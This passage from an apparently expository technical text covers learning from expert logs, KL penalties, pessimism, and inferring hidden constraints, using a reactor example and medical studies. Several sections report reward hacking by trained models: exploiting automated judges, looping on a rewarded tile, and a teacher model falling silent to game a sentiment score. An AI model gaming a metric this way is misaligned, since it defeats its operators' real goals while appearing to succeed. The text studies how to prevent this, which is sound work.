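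Now suppose this judge also releases some people of the same race and age with worse records, and 65% of them miss court. No single threshold fits both decisions, whatever the judge learned in the courtroom. The judge could have done better by releasing more of the first group and fewer of the second.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the New York data. After correction for the number of judges tested, five judges failed when their preferences could depend on race and age, and eight failed when their preferences could depend on race and whether the charge was a felony. These are minimum counts, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. At least five judges also failed when they could care separately about missed court dates, violent crime and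 other crime.

The clearest violations all involved defendants in the fifth with the lowest predicted risk or the fifth with the highest. The judges reacted too little to the difference between these two groups. For defendants in between, every judge's decisions were consistent with good predictions and some set of preferences.

In Rambachan's simulations, an algorithm took over decisions from judges who had failed the test. When it decided only the cases at the two extremes, the results were never worse than the judges' own and were sometimes up to 20% better on a measure that combined missed court dates and detention. When it decided all their cases, the results could be up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to unnecessary detention. A model that replaces experts only where they have been shown to err puts fewer of their hidden objectives at risk.

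Even this test can misclassify a hidden objective as an error. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that judges may learn about family circumstances missing from the data. A single parent without childcare may be more likely to miss a court date, but jailing that parent may also do more harm. A judge who releases such parents out of concern for their children would be releasing risky defendants on purpose, and the test could classify that as poor prediction.

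### Preference and skill in prescribing antibiotics

Doctors often have to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urinary infection before the laboratory result arrives. One who prescribes a lot may be bad at recognizing bacterial infections, or may worry less about antibiotic resistance. The laboratory results can help to separate these explanations. Suppose three doctors each see 100 similar patients, 40 of whom have a bacterial infection:

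| Doctor | Infected patients treated | Uninfected patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 of 40 | 40 of 60 |
| B | 25 of 40 | 10 of 60 |
| C | 25 of 40 | 40 of 60 |

A and B may be equally skilled but weigh missed infections against unnecessary drugs differently. C treats as many uninfected patients as A and as few infected patients as B, so C must be worse at telling infected patients from uninfected ones.

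The economists Michael Ribers and Hannes Ullrich used Danish records to study general practitioners, and found that they varied in diagnostic skill and in how they weighed antibiotic resistance against the benefit of a cure. In their simulations, giving doctors a model's predictions made prescribing more efficient, but reducing total antibiotic use also required a change in incentives, because better predictions correct diagnostic errors without changing doctors' priorities.

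### Swapping the decisions of similar cases

An organization may want to know whether its experts use information missing from the log before it replaces them with a model. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this called ExpertTest. It needs the recorded facts $X$ about each case, the expert's prediction $\hat{Y}$ and the outcome $Y$. If the expert adds nothing to the recorded facts, then among cases with the same $X$ the prediction carries no further information about the outcome:

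$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X.$$

The test looks for evidence against this statement in four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
4. Find how often the swapped data contain fewer errors than the real data, splitting ties at random. A very small share means the expert probably knew something that $X$ leaves out.

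Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient, and the researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The recorded facts were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk in such cases.

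| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The physicians ranked last on accuracy alone. The most accurate cutoff was 7, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, while the physicians sent home about 1%. They were evidently willing to admit many people unnecessarily to avoid missing a dangerous case. A model tuned for accuracy would remove that caution and appear to be a large improvement.

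The swaps showed that the physicians also had information beyond the nine inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine, swapping the decisions would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two. In the other 956, the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap would not have changed the number of errors. If the physicians had known only the nine inputs, a split this uneven would be about as likely as getting at least 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. Across all 1,808 possible pairs, including 265 that did not match exactly, swapping would have increased the errors in 66 pairs and reduced them in four.

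These counts do not depend on how bad each kind of error is, because every harmful swap adds one of each. It sends home the patient who needed care and admits the one who did not. The physicians may have known whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include this, and the hospital's records may not either.

Some of the imbalance may come from how outcomes were defined. Urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome, and only admitted patients could receive it. If a patient would have been treated in hospital but went home and recovered without treatment, that patient was counted as not needing admission. Alur and colleagues think the problem is small here, because a different specialist usually decided on treatment and the data included patients who came back.

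ExpertTest detects information about the outcome the analyst has chosen, and Alur and colleagues state that it does not cover other objectives. Suppose a physician admits one of two otherwise identical patients because that patient lives alone and has no way to get home at night. If those circumstances are unrelated to the three bad outcomes, swapping the two decisions is as likely to reduce the errors as to increase them. A physician whose only extra knowledge was about such circumstances would appear from the test to add nothing.

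The test also assumes that the expert's decision does not change the outcome, so it can't be used for the reactor, where raising the temperature increases the yield.

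## Does keeping the model close to the logged behavior preserve the constraints?

An organization that can't tell which of its experts' habits protect something could try to keep them all by letting the tuned model depart only slightly from what the experts did. Offline RL usually does this through pessimism about actions the log doesn't cover. Developers who start from a clone often add a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's action probabilities move away from the clone's. Developers can use either method without knowing what the hidden objectives are.

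### Pessimism

An algorithm that learns from a log has to guess the value of actions that rarely occur in it. If it then picks the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose value it has guessed too high, and it can't try the action to find out. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{P}(s,a)}\big[\hat{V}(s')\big] - \Gamma(s,a)$$

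$\hat{r}$ is the estimated reward, $\hat{P}$ is the estimated probability of each next situation $s'$, and $\hat{V}$ is the estimated value of that situation. The penalty $\Gamma$ is large where the log has little data. In a simple version, it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the log contains action $a$ in situation $s$.

Researchers designed pessimism to guard against bad estimates of the reward, but the forecast of a 90% yield at 190 °C is correct. A straight line fitted to the logged yields could give that forecast with a small margin of error, in which case a penalty for uncertainty about yield would do little to discourage 190 °C. A penalty based on how few logged batches ran at a given temperature would discourage it, because no batch in the log ran that hot.

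### Good behavior from a wrong reward

Pessimism can nevertheless protect against a wrong reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard logs of simulated robots with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often hopped better than both a policy trained to imitate the log and the policy that had produced it. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the three replacement rewards favored this.

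A smaller example shows why. An agent on a grid should reach a key and avoid lava, and each recording in the log ends if the agent touches lava. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about whatever follows the end of a recording, so it favors paths that continue. The longest recordings are those in which the agent reached the key, because it can stay there indefinitely. The algorithm learned to reach the key under all three wrong rewards, while the clone failed.

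Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm trained on a possibly wrong reward $\tilde{r}$ approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde{r}(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0$$

The cost $c$ is 1 for any combination of situation and action outside the log's support and 0 for any inside it, so the constraint forbids leaving the support, now or later. The proof relies on the log being consistent with every reward function that agrees with it on the recorded steps, including one with a huge penalty everywhere else. A pessimistic algorithm has to do reasonably well under all of these reward functions, so it has to stay where the data are.

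Whether that is good depends on what the support contains. Li and colleagues define a log's positive data bias as $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the most a policy can fall short of the best possible true reward while staying within the support and nearly maximizing some wrong reward. The bias is large when even the worst such policy does almost as well as possible. A log of a single optimal policy has infinite bias, because any policy that stays within its support must act as the optimal policy did.

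The same reasoning gives a safety guarantee. If a log covers only safe situations and some policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic policy will very probably stay within them too, whatever reward it is trained on. Li and colleagues tested this on a safety benchmark by deleting every recorded step that had a safety cost and running ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The resulting policies did about as well as the best specialized methods and had low safety costs, except in one group of tasks where the other methods struggled too. But this approach required a record of which steps were unsafe, which the reactor's two-column log doesn't include.

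### When the support is too wide

In a log of 1,000 batches at a target of 176 °C, the hottest typically reaches about 182 °C. A policy that maximizes yield without leaving the logged temperatures could therefore aim for 182 °C every time, although the operators reached it only by accident. With the usual variation around the new target, about 5% of batches would fail, compared with 0.02% under the operators. That is far better than the 60% at 190 °C, but the safety margin is gone. The operators' margin came from keeping hot batches rare, whereas the policy can use any temperature that appears in the log, however rarely. A longer log makes this worse, because the hottest of a million batches would be close to 186 °C. An algorithm with a penalty for rare actions would choose a somewhat lower temperature, depending on the strength of the penalty.

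The robot experiments had the same weakness. On logs that mixed policies of different skill, training on wrong rewards generally did worse than training on the true one, because many behaviors stayed within the support and only some were good. For a running robot whose recordings all had the same length, wrong rewards at best roughly matched the clone in most cases. Results also depended on the algorithm. CQL, a popular pessimistic method, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the logs of a two-legged walking robot. If the reward omits something important, the varied, exploratory data that engineers often try to collect for offline RL gives the algorithm more room to exploit the omission.

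An unobserved confounder can make even a common action unsafe. Operators lower the target to 172 °C for batches with contaminated raw material. If the log has no column for contamination, pessimism won't make the algorithm do the same, because the log contains many batches run at 176 °C. Running the contaminated batches at 176 °C would raise their failure rate from 0.02% to 1.4%.

### The KL penalty

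For a given situation, let $\pi_0(a)$ be the clone's probability of action $a$ and $R(a)$ the new metric. Tuning with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, measured in nats, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so one adds a term $\lambda\left(\sum_a \pi(a) - 1\right)$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

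$$R(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Tuning multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that depends only on the metric. As *GARDO* (2025) points out, if two actions were equally likely before tuning, their relative probability afterward depends only on the metric.

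For the reactor, treat the temperature of a batch as the action, so that the clone reproduces the log's normal distribution with a mean of 176 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Each degree adds 0.5 points of yield. Multiplying the two factors gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(T-176)^2}{8}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{0.5\,T}{\beta}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(T-176-2/\beta)^2}{8}\right),$$

which is the same bell curve moved up by $2/\beta$ degrees.

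| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Average temperature | Divergence from the clone | Recorded yield | Batches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 °C | 0.5 nats | 84% | 0.23% |
| 0.5 | 180 °C | 2 nats | 85% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 186 °C | 12.5 nats | 88% | 24% |

At 12.5 nats, the tuned model typically chooses a temperature that is about 270,000 times as probable under that model as under the clone, and hotter than any batch the log is likely to contain. A rule limiting the model to the logged temperatures would have stopped it at about 182 °C. The clone's bell curve gives 186 °C a tiny probability, and a strong enough incentive can multiply that probability.

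Nothing in the penalty is specific to 180 °C. Moving the average down to 172 °C is a change of 2 nats, the same as moving it up to 180 °C. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty bounds how far a policy moves but does not control the direction. A plant could avoid most failures by choosing $\beta = 1$, but someone has to know roughly where the purity limit lies to know that 1 is a better choice than 0.2.

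The size of the shift also depends on how much the experts' actions varied. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, the average shifts by $0.5\,\sigma^2/\beta$. A setting that operators always hold within a tenth of a degree will hardly move, whether it prevents an explosion or is just a habit, but a more variable setting can move much further. Suppose the log did record pump trouble, and that operators aim for 172 °C in those batches but the temperature varies with a standard deviation of 4 °C. At $\beta = 1$, the average in those batches would rise by 8 degrees to 180 °C, while ordinary batches would run at 178 °C. The tuned model would therefore run the batches with pump trouble hotter than ordinary ones, although the operators ran them cooler.

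The formula does protect habits that don't affect the metric, because tuning leaves the relative odds of two actions unchanged if they earn the same reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, note that a language model tuned against an automatic checker should therefore keep its original share of wrong answers among those the checker accepts. Ordinary training does not follow the formula, since it adjusts one shared network in small steps and often uses little or no KL penalty. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. When every problem had a different wrong answer, the share of wrong answers among those accepted fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, which is not clearly different from the start, but with larger training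 steps it rose by 60 percentage points. A yield metric that ignores purity resembles the case with one shared wrong answer, because it overlooks the same fault in every batch.

Evidence from language models on the penalty itself is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models to score well with an automated judge, using penalty weights from 0 to 0.1, and evaluated them with a stronger judge. The models exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar extent at every weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that a higher penalty reduces such exploitation at a given divergence, though training may take longer. Many developers have since stopped relying on the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training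 projects that dropped it and calls it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a flawed metric can do without correcting the metric.

### Staying close to an imitation

The penalty measures distance from the clone, which is an approximation of the experts. Suppose the operators would never open a certain valve during a batch, but the clone was trained on too few examples to rule this out and gives it a 1% chance. If the tuned model also opens the valve in 1% of batches, its divergence from the clone is zero, but its divergence from the operators is infinite.

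Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gap matters most in new situations. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to many actions, because the data don't show what the person would have done, and reinforcement learning can find whichever of those actions scores highest. They prove, for an idealized imitator, that after an event that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward while staying within a certain divergence of the imitator. That divergence depends mainly on how briefly the event and the goal can be described, and it is small if both are simple, however careful the demonstrators were. Adding demonstrations reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

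One experiment used the language model Mixtral to simulate both a teacher and a student in conversation. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and its total divergence from the original model over the conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the allowed divergence, but after them the original model also gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher better than this one in 89% of pairs, and better than a teacher trained with a limit of 10 nats in 85%.

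No real system matches the idealized imitator in the proof, and a silent teacher is a mild failure. But the experiment shows that a seemingly tight limit on divergence can still allow a lasting change in behavior. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a whole run instead of the average per step.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator would give it. These probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the plausible models include an accurate one, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrator. They had no practical way to build the imitator, so they could not test it.

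### Rare but enormous errors in the metric

The KL penalty also does little to stop a model from exploiting rare, very large errors in the metric. Suppose the clone has one chance in 100 million of performing a sequence of valve movements that makes a meter record a yield of 10,000%. A tuned model that performs it in one batch in 1,000 raises the average recorded yield by about 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats. Raising the temperature to 186 °C gained 5 points, with a divergence of 12.5 nats.

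Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the metric as what people value plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies score arbitrarily high with almost no divergence from the original model, while doing no better than it on what people value. Capping the metric prevents this, and the plant could do so by rejecting any yield above 100%.

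If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can make the true value as high as one likes, provided the true value has no upper limit. The two reward models they examined, which score language models' answers, appeared light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of these models overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But the theorem for light-tailed error doesn't cover the reactor, where the error is the harm from failed batches. That harm is bounded, but it increases with temperature, as yield does, so it is not independent of what the model is optimizing.

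Two replies from 2026 change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes actions whose probability has multiplied many times over. They prove that capping this divergence limits how far the score can rise, even with heavy tails of a certain type. In tests where they deliberately exaggerated extreme scores, the Rényi penalty also kept the training score better aligned with a stronger evaluator's. It would help with the faulty meter, but for a plain shift in the reactor's temperatures, the order-2 Rényi divergence is just twice the KL divergence, so switching to it only doubles the penalty.

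*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training away from sharp peaks in the metric, where a learned metric is more likely to be wrong. The reactor's yield rises in a straight line, so there is no sharp peak to avoid.

### Penalizing changes in the situations reached

Small changes in a policy's actions can add up to large changes in outcomes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy tuned partly to save money on insulin gives slightly less of it at each step. Its action probabilities stay close to the original policy's, but the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw et al. therefore penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action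 there. They also replace KL divergence with $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows much faster when a policy reaches situations that the original policy rarely reached.

The table gives the median score on the true objective, which the researchers withheld from the tuned policies except in the last row. Higher is better, and the units differ between columns.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose |
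|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Tuned with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Tuned on the true objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the second row. For blood glucose, only the penalty on situations and actions allowed any real improvement on the original policy. But these results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers needed the true objective to identify.

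They also prove a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the metric $\tilde{R}$ and the true objective $R$ under the original policy $\pi_0$, let $J$ be a policy's average score, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of each score under $\pi_0$. For any policy that stays within the original policy's support,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde{R})-J(\pi_0,\tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

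For the reactor, this guarantees that raising the average temperature by up to about 3.3 °C is an improvement if $r = 0.9$, or by up to about 1.8 °C if $r = 0.6$. It is the only result here that gives a definite safe distance from the logged behavior. But nobody can calculate $r$ from a log that omits the true objective.

A metric can also have a high correlation in ordinary cases and a serious flaw in rare ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. The metric ranks the two ordinary answers correctly but gives its highest score to the third, which is the worst. The metric looks informative overall, but tuning the model on it shifts probability toward the third answer.

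Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method still sometimes reached situations the original policy never had, because the network that estimates how unusual each situation is had not trained enough. Training it longer helped. Liu and colleagues also propose choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable true objective with a given correlation to the metric. In their simulations, this approach had better worst-case results and similar scores on the actual objective. A variant that assumes the true objective is a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the evaluation included features missing from training, as happens with a hidden objective. Both versions need someone to choose the correlation.

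### What closeness costs

Methods that keep a model close to the experts' behavior also keep it close to their mistakes. At the plant where heat does no harm and the operator aims for 176 °C out of habit, a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ lets the model gain only one of the seven available points of yield. Pessimism has the same drawback. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), it guarantees that the learned policy can do about as well as any policy the log covers well. That guarantee doesn't extend to the best policy if that policy uses actions the experts never took.

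Staying close to the logged behavior is sometimes worth the drawbacks. In Diplomacy, a program that stayed close to human play did better with human partners than one trained without human data. In medicine, it is harder to tell whether the drawbacks are worth it. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, trained a standard offline RL method, IQL, on the MIMIC-III sepsis records and concluded that it had largely fallen back to copying the clinicians, matching their choice of dose 69% of the time. A variant with an added penalty for distance from the recorded cases matched them 64% of the time overall, but in the last steps of treatment it matched them 86% of the time, compared with 75% for IQL.

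Wanjari considers the variant an improvement, partly because the variant's value estimates were slightly higher for its own choices than for the clinicians'. Those estimates come from the same records and reward, so they can't show whether the 36% of choices that differed would have helped patients. Closer agreement at the end of treatment isn't clear evidence of benefit either, because the records include comfort care.

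## Can the missing constraint be inferred from what experts avoided?

Keeping a model near the logged behavior preserves both useful and useless habits. If engineers could identify the limits the experts respected, they could enforce those limits and let the tuning change everything else. One clue is reward that the experts passed up. The operators could have gained seven points of yield by running at 190 °C but never did, so they may have been respecting a limit.

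*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it. A program trained in a simulator without the lion would take the lower bridge. If it had watched an expert take the other, slower bridge, it could have inferred that something ruled out the lower one, without knowing what.

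Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers limits from what experts avoided in their demonstrations, assuming that they maximized a known reward within those limits. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes an early version, which searches for routes that obey every known rule and score better on the known objective than the demonstrated route. If the demonstrator wanted the best-scoring route, each of these alternatives must break an unknown rule.

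### How much an avoided option reveals

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a probability calculation. They assume that people usually choose courses of action with high reward but do not always choose the best one. If $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of a course of action $\xi$, and $C$ is a set of forbidden things, then

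$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \;\text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ avoiding } C} e^{R(\xi')}.$$

This maximum-entropy model includes as few assumptions as possible about people beyond their preference for reward. Adding a ban lowers $Z(C)$, which makes the observed choices more probable, provided none of them breaks the ban.

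Suppose a person can choose among options with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and makes ten choices that never include the third. Without a ban, $Z = 1 + e + e^2 \approx 11.1$, and the person should pick the third option about two-thirds of the time. With a ban on it, $Z = 1 + e \approx 3.7$. The rewards of the observed choices are the same in both cases and cancel out, so the ban raises the log-likelihood by

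$$10 \ln \frac{1 + e + e^2}{1 + e} \approx 10.9.$$

The ten choices are about 57,000 times as probable with the ban as without it. If they had instead never included the option with a reward of 0, assuming a ban on that option would have made them only about 2.6 times as probable. Avoiding an option is therefore strong evidence of a ban only when the option is tempting.

The result also depends on how strictly people pursue reward, which the analyst must assume or estimate. Doubling all three rewards, which is equivalent to assuming people pursue reward more strictly, raises the result from 10.9 to 20.2.

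Scobee and Sastry's algorithm searches for the ban that would rule out as much probable behavior as possible without ruling out any demonstration. If it could combine bans freely, it would forbid everything that the demonstrations happened not to include. It therefore tests bans on one place, action or feature at a time, adds the best one, and stops when another ban would barely improve the fit.

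In a simulated grid, the algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move anyway. In a second test, Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also banned three clear squares of floor.

Inferring constraints from what experts avoided can miss those that matter only after retraining. Suppose a reactor's seals crack below 150 °C. Yield is also poor at those temperatures, so operators would avoid them even if the seals were sound, and we can't infer the seal constraint from their decisions. If the plant later retrains the model to save energy, low temperatures become attractive, and the constraints inferred by assuming that operators maximized yield won't rule them out.

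The algorithm also requires every demonstration to comply with the ban. In a log of 1,000 batches, the hottest reaches about 182 °C, so the algorithm could ban only temperatures above that, although the operators were aiming for 176 °C. It would do better if the two-column log also recorded the operators' targets.

### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

Checking possible bans one by one becomes impractical when situations and actions vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of bans with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$, which rates each combination of situation and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between the network and a policy:

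1. Train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as possible while avoiding what the network currently forbids.
2. Run this policy in a simulator and record what it does.
3. Adjust the network to give higher ratings to what the experts did and lower ratings to what the policy did.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the experts.

The adjustment in the third step follows the gradient

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla \log \zeta\big].$$

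The two terms cancel for anything that the experts and the policy do equally often. A further training term favors high ratings, so that the network rules out no more than necessary. On the reactor, the first policy would go straight to 190 °C. The operators never did, so the network would lower its rating of that temperature. The next policy would choose the hottest temperature still allowed, and this would repeat until the policy came down to temperatures the operators used.

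Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that can run backward more easily than forward. The experts had stayed out of a region behind the starting point. The trained robots learned to avoid it too, and earned about as much reward as the experts. In a small track game, a program could score more by stepping back and forth onto one rewarded tile than by completing laps as intended. With the learned constraint, the program performed as well as the expert that completed laps.

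These successes required many training runs in a simulator, where a policy could break the constraint without hurting anyone. Without a simulator, a plant would have to try 190 °C in the real reactor. Anwar and colleagues left the problem of learning from logs alone to future work, and mentioned that even building a simulator is difficult for plant controllers.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to rating whole runs in this way. The method multiplies the ratings of the steps, so a run of 100 steps rated 0.99 each gets only 0.37, which can make a policy needlessly cautious. The method can also be too lenient. A run with one doubtful step, rated 0.5, still gets 3.7 times the weight of a safe run if it earns two more units of reward. Their alternative evaluates steps individually and tries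 to keep the value of unfamiliar situations below that of the most similar demonstrated ones. It produces a cautious policy but doesn't identify the constraint.

### From the operators' target to a limit

Control engineers can also infer limits using inverse optimal control. Like the routing method that learned delivery drivers' preferences, it assumes that people chose the best option available, but engineers can use it to look for limits as well as preferences.

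Suppose the operators choose a target temperature $T$ to maximize yield $y(T)$, subject to an unknown limit $T \le L$. At the best target, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for a constrained optimum, must hold:

$$y'(T) = \lambda, \qquad \lambda\,(T - L) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad T \le L.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the yield the operators would gain if the limit were one degree higher. Yield is still rising by half a point per degree at 176 °C, so $\lambda = 0.5$. Since $\lambda$ is not zero, the second condition requires $T = L$, so the inferred limit is 176 °C.

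The purity limit is 180 °C, so the method has recovered the limit and the safety margin together, as a single number. That number is useful while the plant stays the same, because a model capped at 176 °C keeps the operators' low failure rate. But the right margin depends on how much the temperature varies. If the standard deviation doubles from 2 °C to 4 °C, a target of 176 °C lets about 0.8% of batches fail, compared with 0.02% before. If a better controller instead reduces it to 1 °C, the operators could aim for 178 °C and still be two standard deviations below the limit.

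A log with more columns could separate the two. Suppose it recorded which batches had pump trouble, when the standard deviation is 4 °C and the operators aim for 172 °C. If they always stay $k$ standard deviations below the limit, then

$$176 = L - 2k, \qquad 172 = L - 4k,$$

which gives $k = 2$ and $L = 180$. This depends on the operators applying the same rule in both conditions, and on someone having recorded the pump trouble.

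The method provides much less information about the limit if the reward gives the operators no reason to approach it. If yield peaked at 174 °C, they would aim for 174 °C with or without a purity limit. The slope $y'(T)$ would be zero there, so $\lambda$ would be zero too, and the limit could be anywhere from 174 °C upward.

In *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, Papadimitriou and Li (2023) work out when limits can be recovered exactly in systems with several variables, known linear dynamics and a known cost. The analyst must know how many limits there are and which recorded states lie on each one, and the data must include enough different states on the limits. A straight-line limit on a combination of temperature and pressure, for example, takes at least two. Without that knowledge, their algorithm adds one limit at a time and chooses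 the values that come closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. In simulations, it tolerated some measurement noise and imperfect demonstrations.

### Learning a constraint from a fixed log

Applying ICRL to stored records is harder, because the algorithm can't run a policy to find out what the experts avoided. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced a method for this called ICSDICE. It uses stored data to find patterns of behavior that would earn more reward than the experts did, and infers that the constraint must exclude them. But it needs a second set of records, made by policies that may have broken the constraint. A plant whose operators have always been careful has no such records, and making them would mean taking the risks the constraint is supposed to prevent.

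Fang and colleagues, who compared a trained policy's vasopressor doses with those of physicians, tried to generate the missing bad examples. Their Constraint Transformer starts with a model that learns from sepsis records to imitate both the doctors' treatments and the patients' responses. The researchers then use this model to generate treatment sequences with an unusually high total reward, assuming that a policy can beat the doctors' reward only by breaking their unwritten rules. A second network learns to assign low costs to the real sequences and high costs to the generated ones. It takes the patient's history into account, since doctors may treat two patients differently even if their current measurements are the same. An ordinary constrained learning algorithm then uses these costs to train a treatment policy.

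The resulting policy eliminated the very high doses and the sudden changes. Its highest vasopressor dose was 0.11 micrograms per kilogram per minute, although physicians sometimes gave far more. Fang and colleagues consider the policy appropriately cautious. But if some patients needed high doses, the learned constraint would have ruled out treatment they needed.

To judge whether the policy would save lives, Fang and colleagues selected equal numbers of survivors and patients who had died, and ranked them by how closely the policy's doses matched the doctors'. The policy's score is the share of survivors in the better-matching half. If agreement with doctors were unrelated to survival, the score would be about 50%.

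| Policy | Score for both drugs together | Score for vasopressors alone |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy trained with DDPG | 51.15% | 51.45% |
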